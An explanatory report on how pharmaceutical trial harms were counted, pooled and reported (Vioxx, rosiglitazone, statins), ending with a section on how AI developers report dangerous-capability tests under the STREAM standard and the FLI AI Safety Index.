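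Merck also had placebo-controlled data on rofecoxib from two trials in elderly people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. As of September 2000, the relative risk of a serious clotting event in these trials was 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35). The upper limit is well below 2, which is evidence against a doubling of the risk. But the patients took 25 mg, half the VIGOR dose, and many had not been in the trials for long.

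If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of heart attacks, more than flurbiprofen had. But VIGOR's estimate was so imprecise that a 40% reduction also fit the data, so the size of the effect didn't rule out the theory that naproxen protected the heart. The theory's bigger weakness was that nobody had tested naproxen against placebo for preventing heart attacks, as the FDA reviewer Shari Targum pointed out. Naproxen's protection and harm from rofecoxib could also each have explained part of the difference.

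Li's review for the FDA found "clear evidence" that rofecoxib at 50 mg raised the risk of serious cardiovascular events compared with naproxen. On 8 February 2001, the agency consulted a committee of outside experts, who agreed that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. The cardiologist Steven Nissen thought the data suggested that naproxen gave the heart at least some protection, but he also asked whether rofecoxib was riskier than placebo. Berman criticises the committee for leaving that question open without telling the FDA to demand a trial that would answer it.

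The FDA changed Vioxx's label in April 2002, 22 months after receiving the trial results, according to a statement at a Senate Finance Committee hearing. The new label described the trial's heart findings and advised caution in patients with ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries restrict the heart's blood supply.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer trials

The two trials that had reassured Merck about clots also recorded deaths. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used the court documents to compare how Merck's internal analyses, its submissions to the FDA and the journal articles reported those deaths.

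Protocol 091 gave 692 people with Alzheimer's disease rofecoxib (Vioxx) or placebo for a year. Protocol 078 gave the same treatments to 1,457 people with mild memory problems for up to four years, to see whether the drug would delay the disease. On 8 April 2001, a Merck statistician summarised the deaths so far in both trials by intention to treat. There were 34 deaths on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77). In July, Merck sent the FDA figures that added up to 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo, and concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

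The table shows where the difference came from, with rofecoxib figures listed first. The last row combines the deaths within 14 days of treatment that Merck published for protocol 091 with those it sent the FDA for protocol 078.

| Count | Protocol 091 | Protocol 078 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 and 3 | 21 and 9 | 34 and 12 |
| Figures sent to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 and 8 | 15 and 9 | 29 and 17 |
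| Within 14 days of treatment in both trials | 9 and 2 | 15 and 9 | 24 and 11 |

For protocol 078, Merck's submission counted only deaths during treatment or within 14 days of stopping, the same rule as in the invented depression trial. This excluded six deaths on rofecoxib and none on placebo. For protocol 091, Merck counted deaths until three months after the trial, which added one death on rofecoxib and five on placebo. Both rules narrowed the gap in deaths between rofecoxib and placebo.

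The relative risk in the submission was about 1.7, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 3.1, so the difference was no longer significant. If Merck had used the 14-day rule in both trials, the relative risk would have been about 2.2 and the p value about 0.04. On-treatment counting alone therefore does not explain the milder result. Merck may have had an innocent reason for the long window, because one trial included a planned three-month withdrawal phase in which three people on placebo died. But Psaty and Kronmal note that the submission did not clearly explain how Merck arrived at its counts.

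The on-treatment analysis of protocol 078 left out many deaths, though Psaty and Kronmal accept that this kind of analysis is sometimes the better choice. The later article on the trial reported 22 deaths after people had stopped treatment, 17 of them in the rofecoxib group. Twelve of the 22 occurred more than 48 weeks after the last tablet, 11 of them in the rofecoxib group. A sponsor could reasonably report such late deaths separately, because it is hard to attribute a death to a drug the person stopped taking a year earlier. But the plan for these trials specified an intention-to-treat analysis of safety, and Merck had done one by April.

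In December 2001 the FDA asked whether it was ethical to continue protocol 078, and whether the bodies overseeing it knew about the excess deaths in protocol 091. Merck answered that the numerical differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Protocol 078 had no independent safety board, and Merck had not told the ethics committees at the trial sites about the deaths, because it did not believe there was a safety problem.

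Slides Merck had prepared for an internal meeting a month earlier make this answer hard to accept. They covered these two trials and a third that the company had stopped early. Deaths were 2.56 times as common on rofecoxib by intention to treat (p = 0.001) and 2.43 times as common during treatment (p = 0.015). Death from any cause is a common outcome to check, and the first result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 outcomes.

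Merck argued that the excess deaths on rofecoxib could have been due to chance, because no particular cause of death stood out. In the final data, serious clotting events were also equally common in the two groups (relative risk 1.01), which would be odd if rofecoxib was killing people by causing clots. But Kronmal's own analysis of the complete data found 21 deaths from heart disease on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo, with no significant difference in cancer deaths. Assigning a cause of death takes judgement, but counting total deaths does not, and there were 57 on rofecoxib and 29 on placebo.

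Protocol 078 continued for about two more years, during which 20 people on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo died. Significantly more people on rofecoxib than on placebo also developed Alzheimer's disease. Psaty and Kronmal think a safety board would have stopped the trial early.

The published articles included some of these numbers but no statistical tests of them. The 2004 article on protocol 091 reported no drug-related deaths and 11 "non-drug related" deaths, nine of them on rofecoxib. As with the serious adverse events in Study 329, the article relied on someone's opinion about each case instead of a comparison between groups. The article on protocol 078, published in 2005 after the withdrawal, reported the deaths both during and after treatment. Eight of its 11 authors worked for Merck. Both articles concluded that rofecoxib was generally well tolerated.

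### APPROVe and the withdrawal

After VIGOR, Merck considered a trial to measure the heart risk directly, but decided to combine three placebo-controlled trials it was running or planning for other purposes. Together they would have had more than 25,000 patients. Merck completed the joint protocol in October 2002, two and a half years after VIGOR's results.

APPROVe, the first of the three trials, tested whether 25 mg of rofecoxib a day could prevent bowel polyps from coming back, in more than 2,500 people over three years. In September 2004 the results showed more heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib than on placebo, with the gap opening after 18 months. Because the comparison was with placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September.

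There was already a hint of this timing in the final data from the Alzheimer trials, where clotting events were less common on rofecoxib for the first 18 months and more common afterwards. Merck had attributed the change to chance because the overall risk was equal and its pooled data did not show the same pattern. That was defensible in 2003, although Merck had again interpreted an ambiguous result in the drug's favour.

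HealthDay reported a longer follow-up of APPROVe, in which 59 people on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo had a heart attack or stroke or died of certain causes, mainly cardiovascular. The researchers thought the data were compatible with an early increase in risk that persisted for about a year after treatment. If so, a 14-day window would have missed part of the harm. In *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Jenkins and Seligman told the FDA's management that the agency had concluded from its own review that all three COX-2 drugs on the US market raised the risk of serious cardiovascular events compared with placebo. Naproxen may still have protected some patients in VIGOR, but that can't have been the whole explanation. Judging whether anyone could have known this before 2004 requires the cumulative analyses of all the rofecoxib trials.

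### Merck's defence

Merck has consistently denied wrongdoing. When the journal published its expression of concern, the company answered that the article "fairly and accurately described" VIGOR, that the three heart attacks occurred after a cut-off set in advance and did not materially change the conclusions, and that it had disclosed them to the FDA in 2000, according to the trade magazine MM&M. Merck did send the FDA the final VIGOR data in October 2000, a month before the article appeared, and presented them at the public meeting in February 2001. The company was therefore probably not trying to bury the three heart attacks, but most doctors read journals, not FDA briefing papers.

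*Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006), a letter from the company to a medical journal, called any suggestion that Merck had acted improperly "simply false".

The longest defence of Merck is the Martin report. In November 2004, Merck's board appointed a committee to investigate senior managers, and the committee hired John Martin, a former federal judge at a New York law firm. Martin and a team of 14 lawyers spent 20 months interviewing employees, with access to millions of pages of documents. Their 1,700-page report cost about $21 million and found that management had "acted with integrity", according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006). It found "no basis" for the claim that senior officials had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits, as quoted in FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*.

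The report accepted that Merck's scientists had been wrong about the cause of the heart attacks, but concluded that they had not concealed the risk. It found that before APPROVe, none of the senior scientists believed Vioxx caused clots. Several executives told the investigators that they or their relatives had taken the drug until the day it was withdrawn, according to a passage reproduced by the Pharma Marketing Network, a critical blog. If true, these accounts are good evidence that the executives sincerely believed the drug was safe, but they come from the people under investigation.

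The report is also a sponsor's account of itself. A securities lawyer uninvolved in the Merck cases told the Los Angeles Times (in *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*) that lawyers in Martin's position are "not paid to be impartial". Outsiders can't check what the witnesses said, because the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana refused the plaintiffs' request for the interview notes (*In re*, 2007). It ruled that the investigation's main purpose was to help with possible litigation. The judge also observed that the plaintiffs had access to the same employees and documents, so they could have found damaging evidence themselves.

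### Knowledge and intent

Several of the critics had competing interests of their own. Plaintiffs' lawyers paid Kronmal as an expert witness from 2005 to 2007 and commented on the report that led to the Alzheimer article. Psaty had no role in the lawsuits but had testified about Vioxx in the Senate. O'Neil (2012) disclosed in *How Big Pharma Cooks Data* that David Madigan, a Columbia University statistician who lectured on the case, was a paid consultant in litigation against Merck. James Wright, who told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ that the *New England Journal of Medicine* should have reacted in 2001, had worked for five law firms on Vioxx cases.

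These payments give less reason to doubt the death counts than to doubt the interpretation of them. The counts, 34 deaths against 12, are from Merck's own statistician, and anyone can check the subtraction. But lawyers choose exhibits that help their clients, so a memo in which Merck's scientists argued carefully and honestly about the deaths might never have become an exhibit.

The documents are strong evidence of what people at Merck knew. At least two VIGOR authors knew of three more heart attacks in time to include them in the article. By April 2001 the company had an analysis showing that the death rate in the Alzheimer trials was roughly three times as high with Vioxx as with placebo. Three months later it sent the FDA a count that showed a smaller difference. In December it told the agency that the differences looked like chance, although its own slides gave a p value of 0.001. It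 did not submit the combined intention-to-treat analyses until 2003.

The court documents are much weaker evidence of motive than of what Merck did. Someone planning to deceive the FDA might have combined two counting windows to shrink the gap, but someone convinced that rofecoxib was safe might have done the same without noticing, because each window had a justification and the result matched what they expected. The naproxen theory gave Merck's scientists a respectable reason to discount VIGOR, and the clotting data from the Alzheimer trials supported that theory for several years. The December letter is the hardest to reconcile with good faith, but it does not show whether the people who wrote it had seen the slides.

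Merck announced the imbalance in the VIGOR trial's heart data within weeks of seeing it, and the FDA had the complete heart attack counts by October 2000. Merck withheld its most alarming analysis of deaths for about two years, but no public document establishes whether it meant to deceive. The STREAM proposal for AI model reports therefore overstates the evidence when it cites Vioxx as a case in which Merck purposely obscured worrying heart data for five years.

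## What pooling trials found that single trials missed

Most single trials are too small to detect a serious harm, but companies often run dozens of trials of the same drug, and a meta-analysis can pool their results. In the earlier example of a drug that raises a risk from 1% to 2%, one trial with 1,000 patients per group has 45% power to detect the increase. Pooling three such trials raises the power to 89%. If the sponsor reports them separately, there is about a one in six chance that all three results will be null.

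Researchers first compare the drug with its control inside each trial. They then average the trials' results on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

pooled log relative risk = sum of (weight × log relative risk) / sum of weights

A pooled analysis weights each trial by 1 divided by the variance of its log relative risk. For rare events, the variance is roughly 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups, so even a huge trial gets little weight if it has only three events. One trial with 20 events on the drug and 10 on placebo gives a relative risk of 2.0, with a confidence interval of 0.94 to 4.25. Pooling three such trials gives the same relative risk but narrows the interval to 1.29 to 3.09, which excludes 1.

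Combining patients from many trials as if they had been in one big trial can give the wrong answer. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, pooled 33 trials of a diabetes drug. When they compared the groups within each trial and averaged the results, the odds of a heart attack were 17% higher on rosiglitazone. But adding up all the patients makes the drug seem to protect the heart, because heart attacks affected 1.24% of people on rosiglitazone and 1.43% of those on other treatments. This can happen when some trials put more people on the drug than on the control, and those trials enrol healthier patients.

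Some pooled analyses use only each trial's reported totals. Others use individual patients' records, which let researchers apply one definition of a harm to every trial and see when each event happened.

### Two cumulative analyses of Vioxx

A cumulative meta-analysis adds trial results in date order and repeats the pooling after each addition. It shows when the combined data first pointed to a harm, even if no one combined them at the time. Two groups did this for rofecoxib (Vioxx) after Merck withdrew it.

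Jüni and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, searched published trials and the FDA's files and found 18 trials that compared rofecoxib with placebo or another painkiller in patients with long-term joint, muscle or back problems. They counted the heart attacks in those trials. Joseph Ross and colleagues (2009) used patient records from all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials of the drug, which included 20,152 people, and counted deaths from any cause together with clotting events.

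| Analysis | Data up to | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jüni, any comparison drug or placebo | End of 2000 | 2.30 | 1.22 to 4.33 | 0.010 |
| Jüni, any comparison drug or placebo | End of 2001 | 2.24 | 1.24 to 4.02 | 0.007 |
| Ross, placebo only | December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | 0.07 |
| Ross, placebo only | June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | 0.05 |
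| Ross, placebo only | April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | 0.02 |
| Ross, placebo only | September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | below 0.001 |

Jüni and colleagues concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier. Their figure for 2000 is based on only 52 heart attacks, and probably almost half of them came from the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen. The result therefore depends heavily on whether naproxen protects the heart. They found little evidence that the risk varied with the comparison drug (p = 0.41), but a test based on so few events could miss a real difference.

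The better evidence against the naproxen explanation came from 11 observational studies, in which people taking naproxen had 14% fewer heart attacks. Naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to explain the VIGOR result without any harm from rofecoxib. People outside trials may take naproxen less regularly than trial patients do, so these studies could understate its protection, but hardly by enough to account for the difference.

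Ross's analysis avoids the problem by comparing the drug only with placebo. It also included six unpublished trials that became available only through the lawsuits, according to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*. A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". All the authors were or had been consultants for people suing Merck.

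The spokesman named no particular flaw in the quoted statement, but the choice of outcome is open to argument. Ross and colleagues included all deaths and used events as the trial investigators had reported them, whereas Merck had paid outside specialists to judge each suspected clot. In the Alzheimer trials, deaths were much more common among patients taking rofecoxib but clotting events were not, so including deaths raised the estimated risk. Including them is still reasonable, since a death matters to patients whatever its cause.

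Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If researchers test the growing data on a harmless drug four times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 13%, and with ten tests it is about 19%. Trial statisticians therefore use a stricter threshold at each test, and one common rule for four tests requires a p value below about 0.018. By that standard, Jüni's result for 2000 would pass, Ross's result for April 2002 would narrowly miss, and only the result for September 2004 would clearly pass.

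A company doesn't need that much certainty to investigate further. Ross's estimate for December 2000 was not significant, but it is about four times as likely if the drug doubles the risk as if it has no effect. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should then have put the probability of a doubled risk at about 80%. This would have justified the dedicated heart trial that Merck considered and rejected. By June 2001 the estimate had fallen to 1.35, with an interval that just excludes a doubling, so the early figure was probably too high.

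The cumulative analyses therefore support a strong warning and a proper trial by 2001. It is less clear whether they support withdrawal by then, because that decision also depended on how much patients benefited from fewer ulcers.

### Rosiglitazone and the trials with no events

GSK's rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1999. The European regulator first rejected it, then authorised it in 2000. It also asked for a long-term trial of the drug's effects on the heart, which became the RECORD trial. Sales reached about $3.3 billion in 2006.

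In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, including many unpublished ones whose results were in the company's public register. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on the drug (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), and the odds of death from heart disease or stroke were 1.64 times as high (0.98 to 2.74). Most of the trials were small and short, and none had been designed to study the heart.

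Many of the trials had no heart attacks in either group, so their odds ratios couldn't be calculated without dividing zero by zero. Nissen and Wolski left such trials out, as researchers usually do. The alternative is to add a small number, typically 0.5, to every count, but this can distort the result. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 200 people and a placebo to 100, and nobody has a heart attack. After the correction, the odds are 0.5 to 200.5 on the drug and 0.5 to 100.5 on placebo, so the odds ratio is about 0.5. The trial then counts as weak evidence that the drug halves the risk, even though nobody in either group had a heart attack. Adding a larger number to the counts in the larger group avoids this.

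Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) tested how much the choice of trials mattered in *Rosiglitazone*. They found 12 more trials on GSK's website that met Nissen and Wolski's criteria but had no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. They also separated out the trials in which rosiglitazone was the only difference between the groups, because in other trials the control group took a different diabetes drug.

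| Trials and method | p value, heart attack | p value, cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski's 42 trials, odds ratio | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Only trials where rosiglitazone was the sole difference, odds ratio | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| All 54 trials, including those with no events, difference in risk | 0.06 | 0.16 |

All three approaches are defensible. A trial with no heart attacks gives no information about whether a drug multiplies the risk, but it does suggest that any extra risk is small in absolute terms. Almost all of Friedrich and colleagues' estimates pointed towards harm, so the dispute over significance was partly about whether the p-value for the same modest signal fell above or below 0.05.

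Unequal dropout could have exaggerated rosiglitazone's apparent heart attack risk. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a set of 54 rosiglitazone trials presented to the FDA in 2010. In two thirds of them, patients in the control group were more likely to leave early, so there was less time to record heart attacks among them.

GSK said that the 2007 analysis rested on incomplete evidence. But according to Friedrich and colleagues, pooled analyses by GSK itself and by the FDA had supported the 2007 findings. *Rosiglitazone, marketing, and medical science* (2010) reports that US congressional investigators later concluded that GSK's executives had "focused on strategies to minimize or misrepresent findings" about the heart risk. One strategy was to shift attention to RECORD, a trial that was still running.

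*Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the final results of the RECORD trial, which compared rosiglitazone with standard drugs in 4,447 patients over an average of 5.5 years. Hospital admissions and deaths from cardiovascular causes were about equally common in the two groups (hazard ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16). For heart attacks the hazard ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), which is compatible both with no effect and with Nissen and Wolski's 1.43. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which could have affected decisions about whom to admit to hospital and which events to report.

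In 2010 European regulators suspended rosiglitazone, while the FDA restricted it to patients in a special programme. The FDA then asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-evaluate the events in RECORD, and Duke's review confirmed the original findings. In November 2013 the FDA removed most of the restrictions. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes the agency as saying that RECORD's data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007. That is true, but RECORD also had too few heart attacks to refute the signal. The FDA acknowledged that "some scientific uncertainty" remained, in a statement quoted in MDedge's *FDA lifts rosiglitazone prescribing restrictions*.

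By 2020 GSK had made patient records available to outside researchers. For the 33 trials with these records, Wallach and colleagues found odds ratios of 1.54 for heart failure (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.09) and 1.17 for heart attack (0.92 to 1.51). Adding trials for which they had only summaries lowered the heart attack figure to 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35). In most of the trials they could check, the patient records contained more heart attacks than GSK's summaries. The summaries may have missed some, or the researchers may have used a broader list of dictionary terms to identify heart attacks.

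After a critic questioned the reanalysis's numbers, Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021) reported in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data* that they had undercounted deaths in four trials. The 2020 paper counted 60 deaths across all 33 trials, but GSK's study report for one of them, ADOPT, lists 96, half of them during treatment. The researchers think they never received ADOPT's complete file of deaths, perhaps because GSK had removed details that could identify patients. They couldn't check because their data access had expired before the questions arrived. They say their overall conclusions still hold, but the paper's estimates for deaths are unreliable.

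Few dispute that rosiglitazone causes heart failure, which regulators had warned about before 2007. The evidence on heart attacks fits either no effect or a modest increase, and pooling the same trials again is unlikely to settle which. A large blinded trial could, but nobody has much reason to run one now that the drug is off the market in most countries.

### Statins and muscle pain

Pooled data mostly disproved critics' suspicion that statin trials had missed a common harm. Roughly one in ten people who take a statin stop because of symptoms, most often muscle pain. In 2012 and 2013, articles claimed that statins caused side effects in about a fifth of patients. Blinded trials had found little difference between statins and placebo, but critics argued that trial staff had not asked about muscle symptoms and that run-in periods had removed the people who had them.

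Reith, Baigent and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*, pooled the records of 123,940 people in 19 blinded trials that compared a statin with placebo. Over about four years, 27.1% of people on a statin and 26.6% on placebo reported muscle pain or weakness (rate ratio 1.03, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.06). A trial with 10,000 people in each group would have had only about a 13% chance of detecting a difference that small.

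Nearly all the excess muscle pain on statins occurred in the first year, when the rate of reports was 1.07 times the rate on placebo (1.04 to 1.10). At that ratio, the statin causes 0.07 out of every 1.07 reports, or about one in 15, and the other 14 would have occurred anyway.

The researchers tested the critics' objections directly:

- **Passive ascertainment.** The share of people who reported muscle symptoms in the first year ranged from 1.0% in one trial to 60.5% in another, mainly because some trials asked much more actively. If passive methods had hidden a large effect, the trials that asked actively should have found it, but the rate ratio did not vary with the reporting rate.
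- **Run-ins.** The first-year rate ratio was similar in trials with a statin run-in, a placebo run-in and no run-in. Reith and colleagues added this comparison after planning the study.
- **Selective publication.** They used every recorded muscle event, published or not, and found no sign that incomplete publication had seriously biased earlier estimates. Cai and colleagues, who relied on published trials, had found an almost identical odds ratio of 1.06.

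The answer on ascertainment is convincing for the relative risk but less so for the absolute risk. Reith and colleagues estimate 11 extra reports per 1,000 people in the first year, but this is an average over trials with very different ways of asking about symptoms. With a rate ratio of 1.07, there would be fewer than one extra case per 1,000 in a trial where 1% of people on placebo report symptoms, and about 25 in a trial where 60% do. The researchers also can't fully explain why the ratio stayed constant, since more active questioning should pick up more unrelated aches and pull the ratio towards 1.

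The trials excluded people known to have reacted badly to a statin, but few such people existed at the time, because most of the trials had finished enrolling before statins were in common use. Blinded rechallenge trials do recruit people who stopped a statin because of side effects, and give them a statin or an identical placebo, often each in turn.

*Intolerance upon statin rechallenge* (Kraut, Wierenga and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eight of these trials. In the seven that measured intolerance, participants could not tolerate the treatment in 36% of cases on a statin and 26% on placebo (relative risk 1.40, confidence interval 1.23 to 1.60). Average symptom scores differed by about one point out of 100, which was not significant, but a few people can have severe pain without changing the average much.

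By the same calculation as before, the statin caused about 29% of the intolerance in these patients, compared with about 7% of muscle reports in the large trials. Intolerance and muscle reports are different outcomes, but the gap suggests that some people who blame statins for their symptoms are right. Most of the rechallenge trials inferred intolerance from people stopping the treatment or leaving the trial, and most treatment periods lasted only three to 12 weeks. If symptoms take months to develop or fade, as some observational studies suggest, these trials would understate the statin's effect.

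In 2026 the same group tested 66 of the side effects listed on statin labels (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*). They left out muscle problems and diabetes, which earlier analyses had confirmed. To limit false alarms, they used a later version of the false-discovery method that Mehrotra and Heyse proposed in 2004. Only four effects were significantly more common on a statin than on placebo: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine, and swelling from retained fluid. The liver findings were stronger at higher doses, which supports a real effect, but the other two findings were not. The researchers found no significant excess of memory loss, depression, sleep problems or sexual dysfunction.

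For an event that affects 1% of people a year, the pooled trials had about 80% power to detect a 9% increase, before any correction for multiple tests. Power was much lower for rare events, and also lower for complaints that staff seldom recorded. Four of the 19 trials, with 38% of the participants, mainly recorded serious adverse events, though three of them also recorded a selected list of others. These trials would have missed most sexual problems, as antidepressant trials did when they relied on patients to report them unprompted. The null results for such complaints are good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one.

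Reith and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 200,000 people in Britain stopped taking statins in the six months after the false alarm of 2012 and 2013. Depending on how many resumed treatment, this could lead to 2,000 to 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events over a decade.

### Errors that all the trials share

Pooling reduces random error, because chance differences between trials tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce an error that runs in the same direction in every trial. In an earlier example, a drug doubled a risk, but staff recorded only 30% of events on the drug and 60% on placebo, which left six recorded events in each group. One such trial gives a relative risk of 1.0 with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 3.1, which includes the true value of 2. Pooling ten such trials still gives 1.0, but the interval narrows to 0.70 to 1.43 and wrongly excludes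 2.

Unrelated events cause a similar problem. If they raise the counts from 20 and 10 to 40 and 30, ten pooled trials give a relative risk of 1.33, with an interval from 1.15 to 1.55. The pooled analysis detects the harm but greatly understates it, and the narrow interval makes the wrong figure look reliable. The statin analysis is more trustworthy than these examples because its trials asked about muscle pain in very different ways, so they are unlikely to have shared an error.

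Pooling can't correct bad coding either. The FDA had experts reclassify the events from the antidepressant trials in young people before combining them. If it had pooled the companies' original codes, it would have left out every suicide attempt coded as "emotional lability". Pooling also can't recover symptoms that patients never mentioned and staff never asked about.

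## What AI developers' reports say about their capability tests

Leading AI developers usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research separately in the reports they publish when they release a model. For each, they describe the tests and give the model's scores, often next to those of earlier models or human experts. They then state whether the model has crossed a threshold in their safety framework, a published policy on which abilities would require stronger safeguards.

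### From a test score to a claim about danger

Developers can't let people build a real weapon with a model's help, so they test abilities that a weapon-maker would need. For example, a developer worried about a novice making a known virus might ask the model what went wrong in a series of failed experiments, because a novice's experiments will often fail. If the model does worse than science students, the developer concludes that it could not guide a novice through the laboratory work, which is much harder than the test.

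A high score on a capability test is much weaker evidence than a low one. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on which science students score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks an expert's ability to solve laboratory problems, but a higher score is only slight evidence that it has that ability, so the developer has to test further.

A low score on a capability test is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. That probability corresponds to the statistical power of a drug trial, and weak elicitation lowers it. Once a model outscores human experts, the test can no longer rule out danger. The developer then needs harder tests or other evidence, or has to accept that the model may be dangerous and rely on safeguards.

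### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard proposed in 2025, has 28 criteria in six groups and applies to benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed the criteria from a checklist for AI test reports that one of them had written in 2024. They revised their draft after 23 experts, including some at AI companies, commented on it.

| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
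|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | How many questions the test has, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | How testers prompted the model, and which tools it could use |
| Performance | Average or best scores, with confidence intervals and the number of runs |
| Baseline | How well human experts did, and how much time they had |
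| Interpretation | Which results would have changed the conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

A report earns half a point on each criterion for meeting the minimum and a full point for giving more detail. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of the methods used in each test. A full point also requires details such as the limits on computing time.

The standard gives an invented example in which a model scores 47% under standard conditions and 53% with better scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools. With that scaffolding, more computing time and the best of five attempts, it scores 64%. A developer that published only the first score would make the model look much weaker than it is.

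The criterion that a report should state what would have changed its conclusion resembles the rule that a trial should name its main outcome in advance. In another invented example, a developer tells British and American government institutes which results would raise its risk rating before it runs the tests. The rating goes up if the model meets three of five conditions, such as beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks or raising novices' performance by 30 percentage points. The developer can still change its mind afterwards, but it has to say so.

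### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard all three researchers had helped to write. For most tests, two of them graded the report independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. Only one did the initial grading of the Gemini report because they were short of time. They invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the grades.

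Of the 23 criteria in the summary, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were partly met. No report even partly met the other seven, which included an example question from the test, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have falsified the conclusion. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. The Gemini report at least partly met no more than five of 19 for any test.

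Some of the omissions made it hard to tell how capable a model was. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that Gemini had improved but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the rest. On one test, the experts had faced a harder format, which makes the model look better by comparison. OpenAI had also used an easier format of a virology test, and two models that had tied scored differently in a later rerun using the harder format.

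Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not judge how hard the questions were. A test with so few questions also gives an imprecise score. If a model answers 20 of 33 correctly (61%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 77%.

A common criticism is that developers' published results often do not support their conclusions, and the o3 report is also an example of this. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its "high" threshold. It reported four biology tests, and o3 scored close to the ceiling on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. These scores could not rule out the dangerous ability, and OpenAI did not explain why it still placed o3 below the threshold. It may have had good reasons, such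 as evidence from other tests, but readers could not assess them.

According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally before testing. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but not how it would combine the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably prefer an overall judgement to a fixed rule while the science is young. They suggest that a developer could still publish in advance an example of results that would worry it, without committing to act on them.

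Three reports are a small sample, and the models they cover have long been superseded. The reports were also among the most detailed available. Other companies had either published no report on their main model or disclosed too little about these tests for their reports to be graded.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit, but it covers general benchmarks, not tests for dangerous capabilities. It collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the results it compared, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. In drug trials, by contrast, companies have often reported harms at least as fully as academic researchers. The missing settings probably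 matter, because when several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

### Reports from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent models. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies on that evidence. For risk assessment, which includes capability tests, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai received failing grades.

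The grades are the panel's opinions, formed without fixed weights for combining the evidence. The institute also had to assume that the companies' reports were truthful. Its summaries of those reports are more informative than the grades because they show each developer's argument. The table gives the arguments about biological and chemical weapons.

| Model | Developer's conclusion | Main reason |
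|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Uncertain for known weapons, so safeguards are required; below the threshold for new ones | Experts found it good at combining published research but weak at new approaches |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | "High" but below "Critical" | It fell short of preset scores on tests of independent laboratory and design work |
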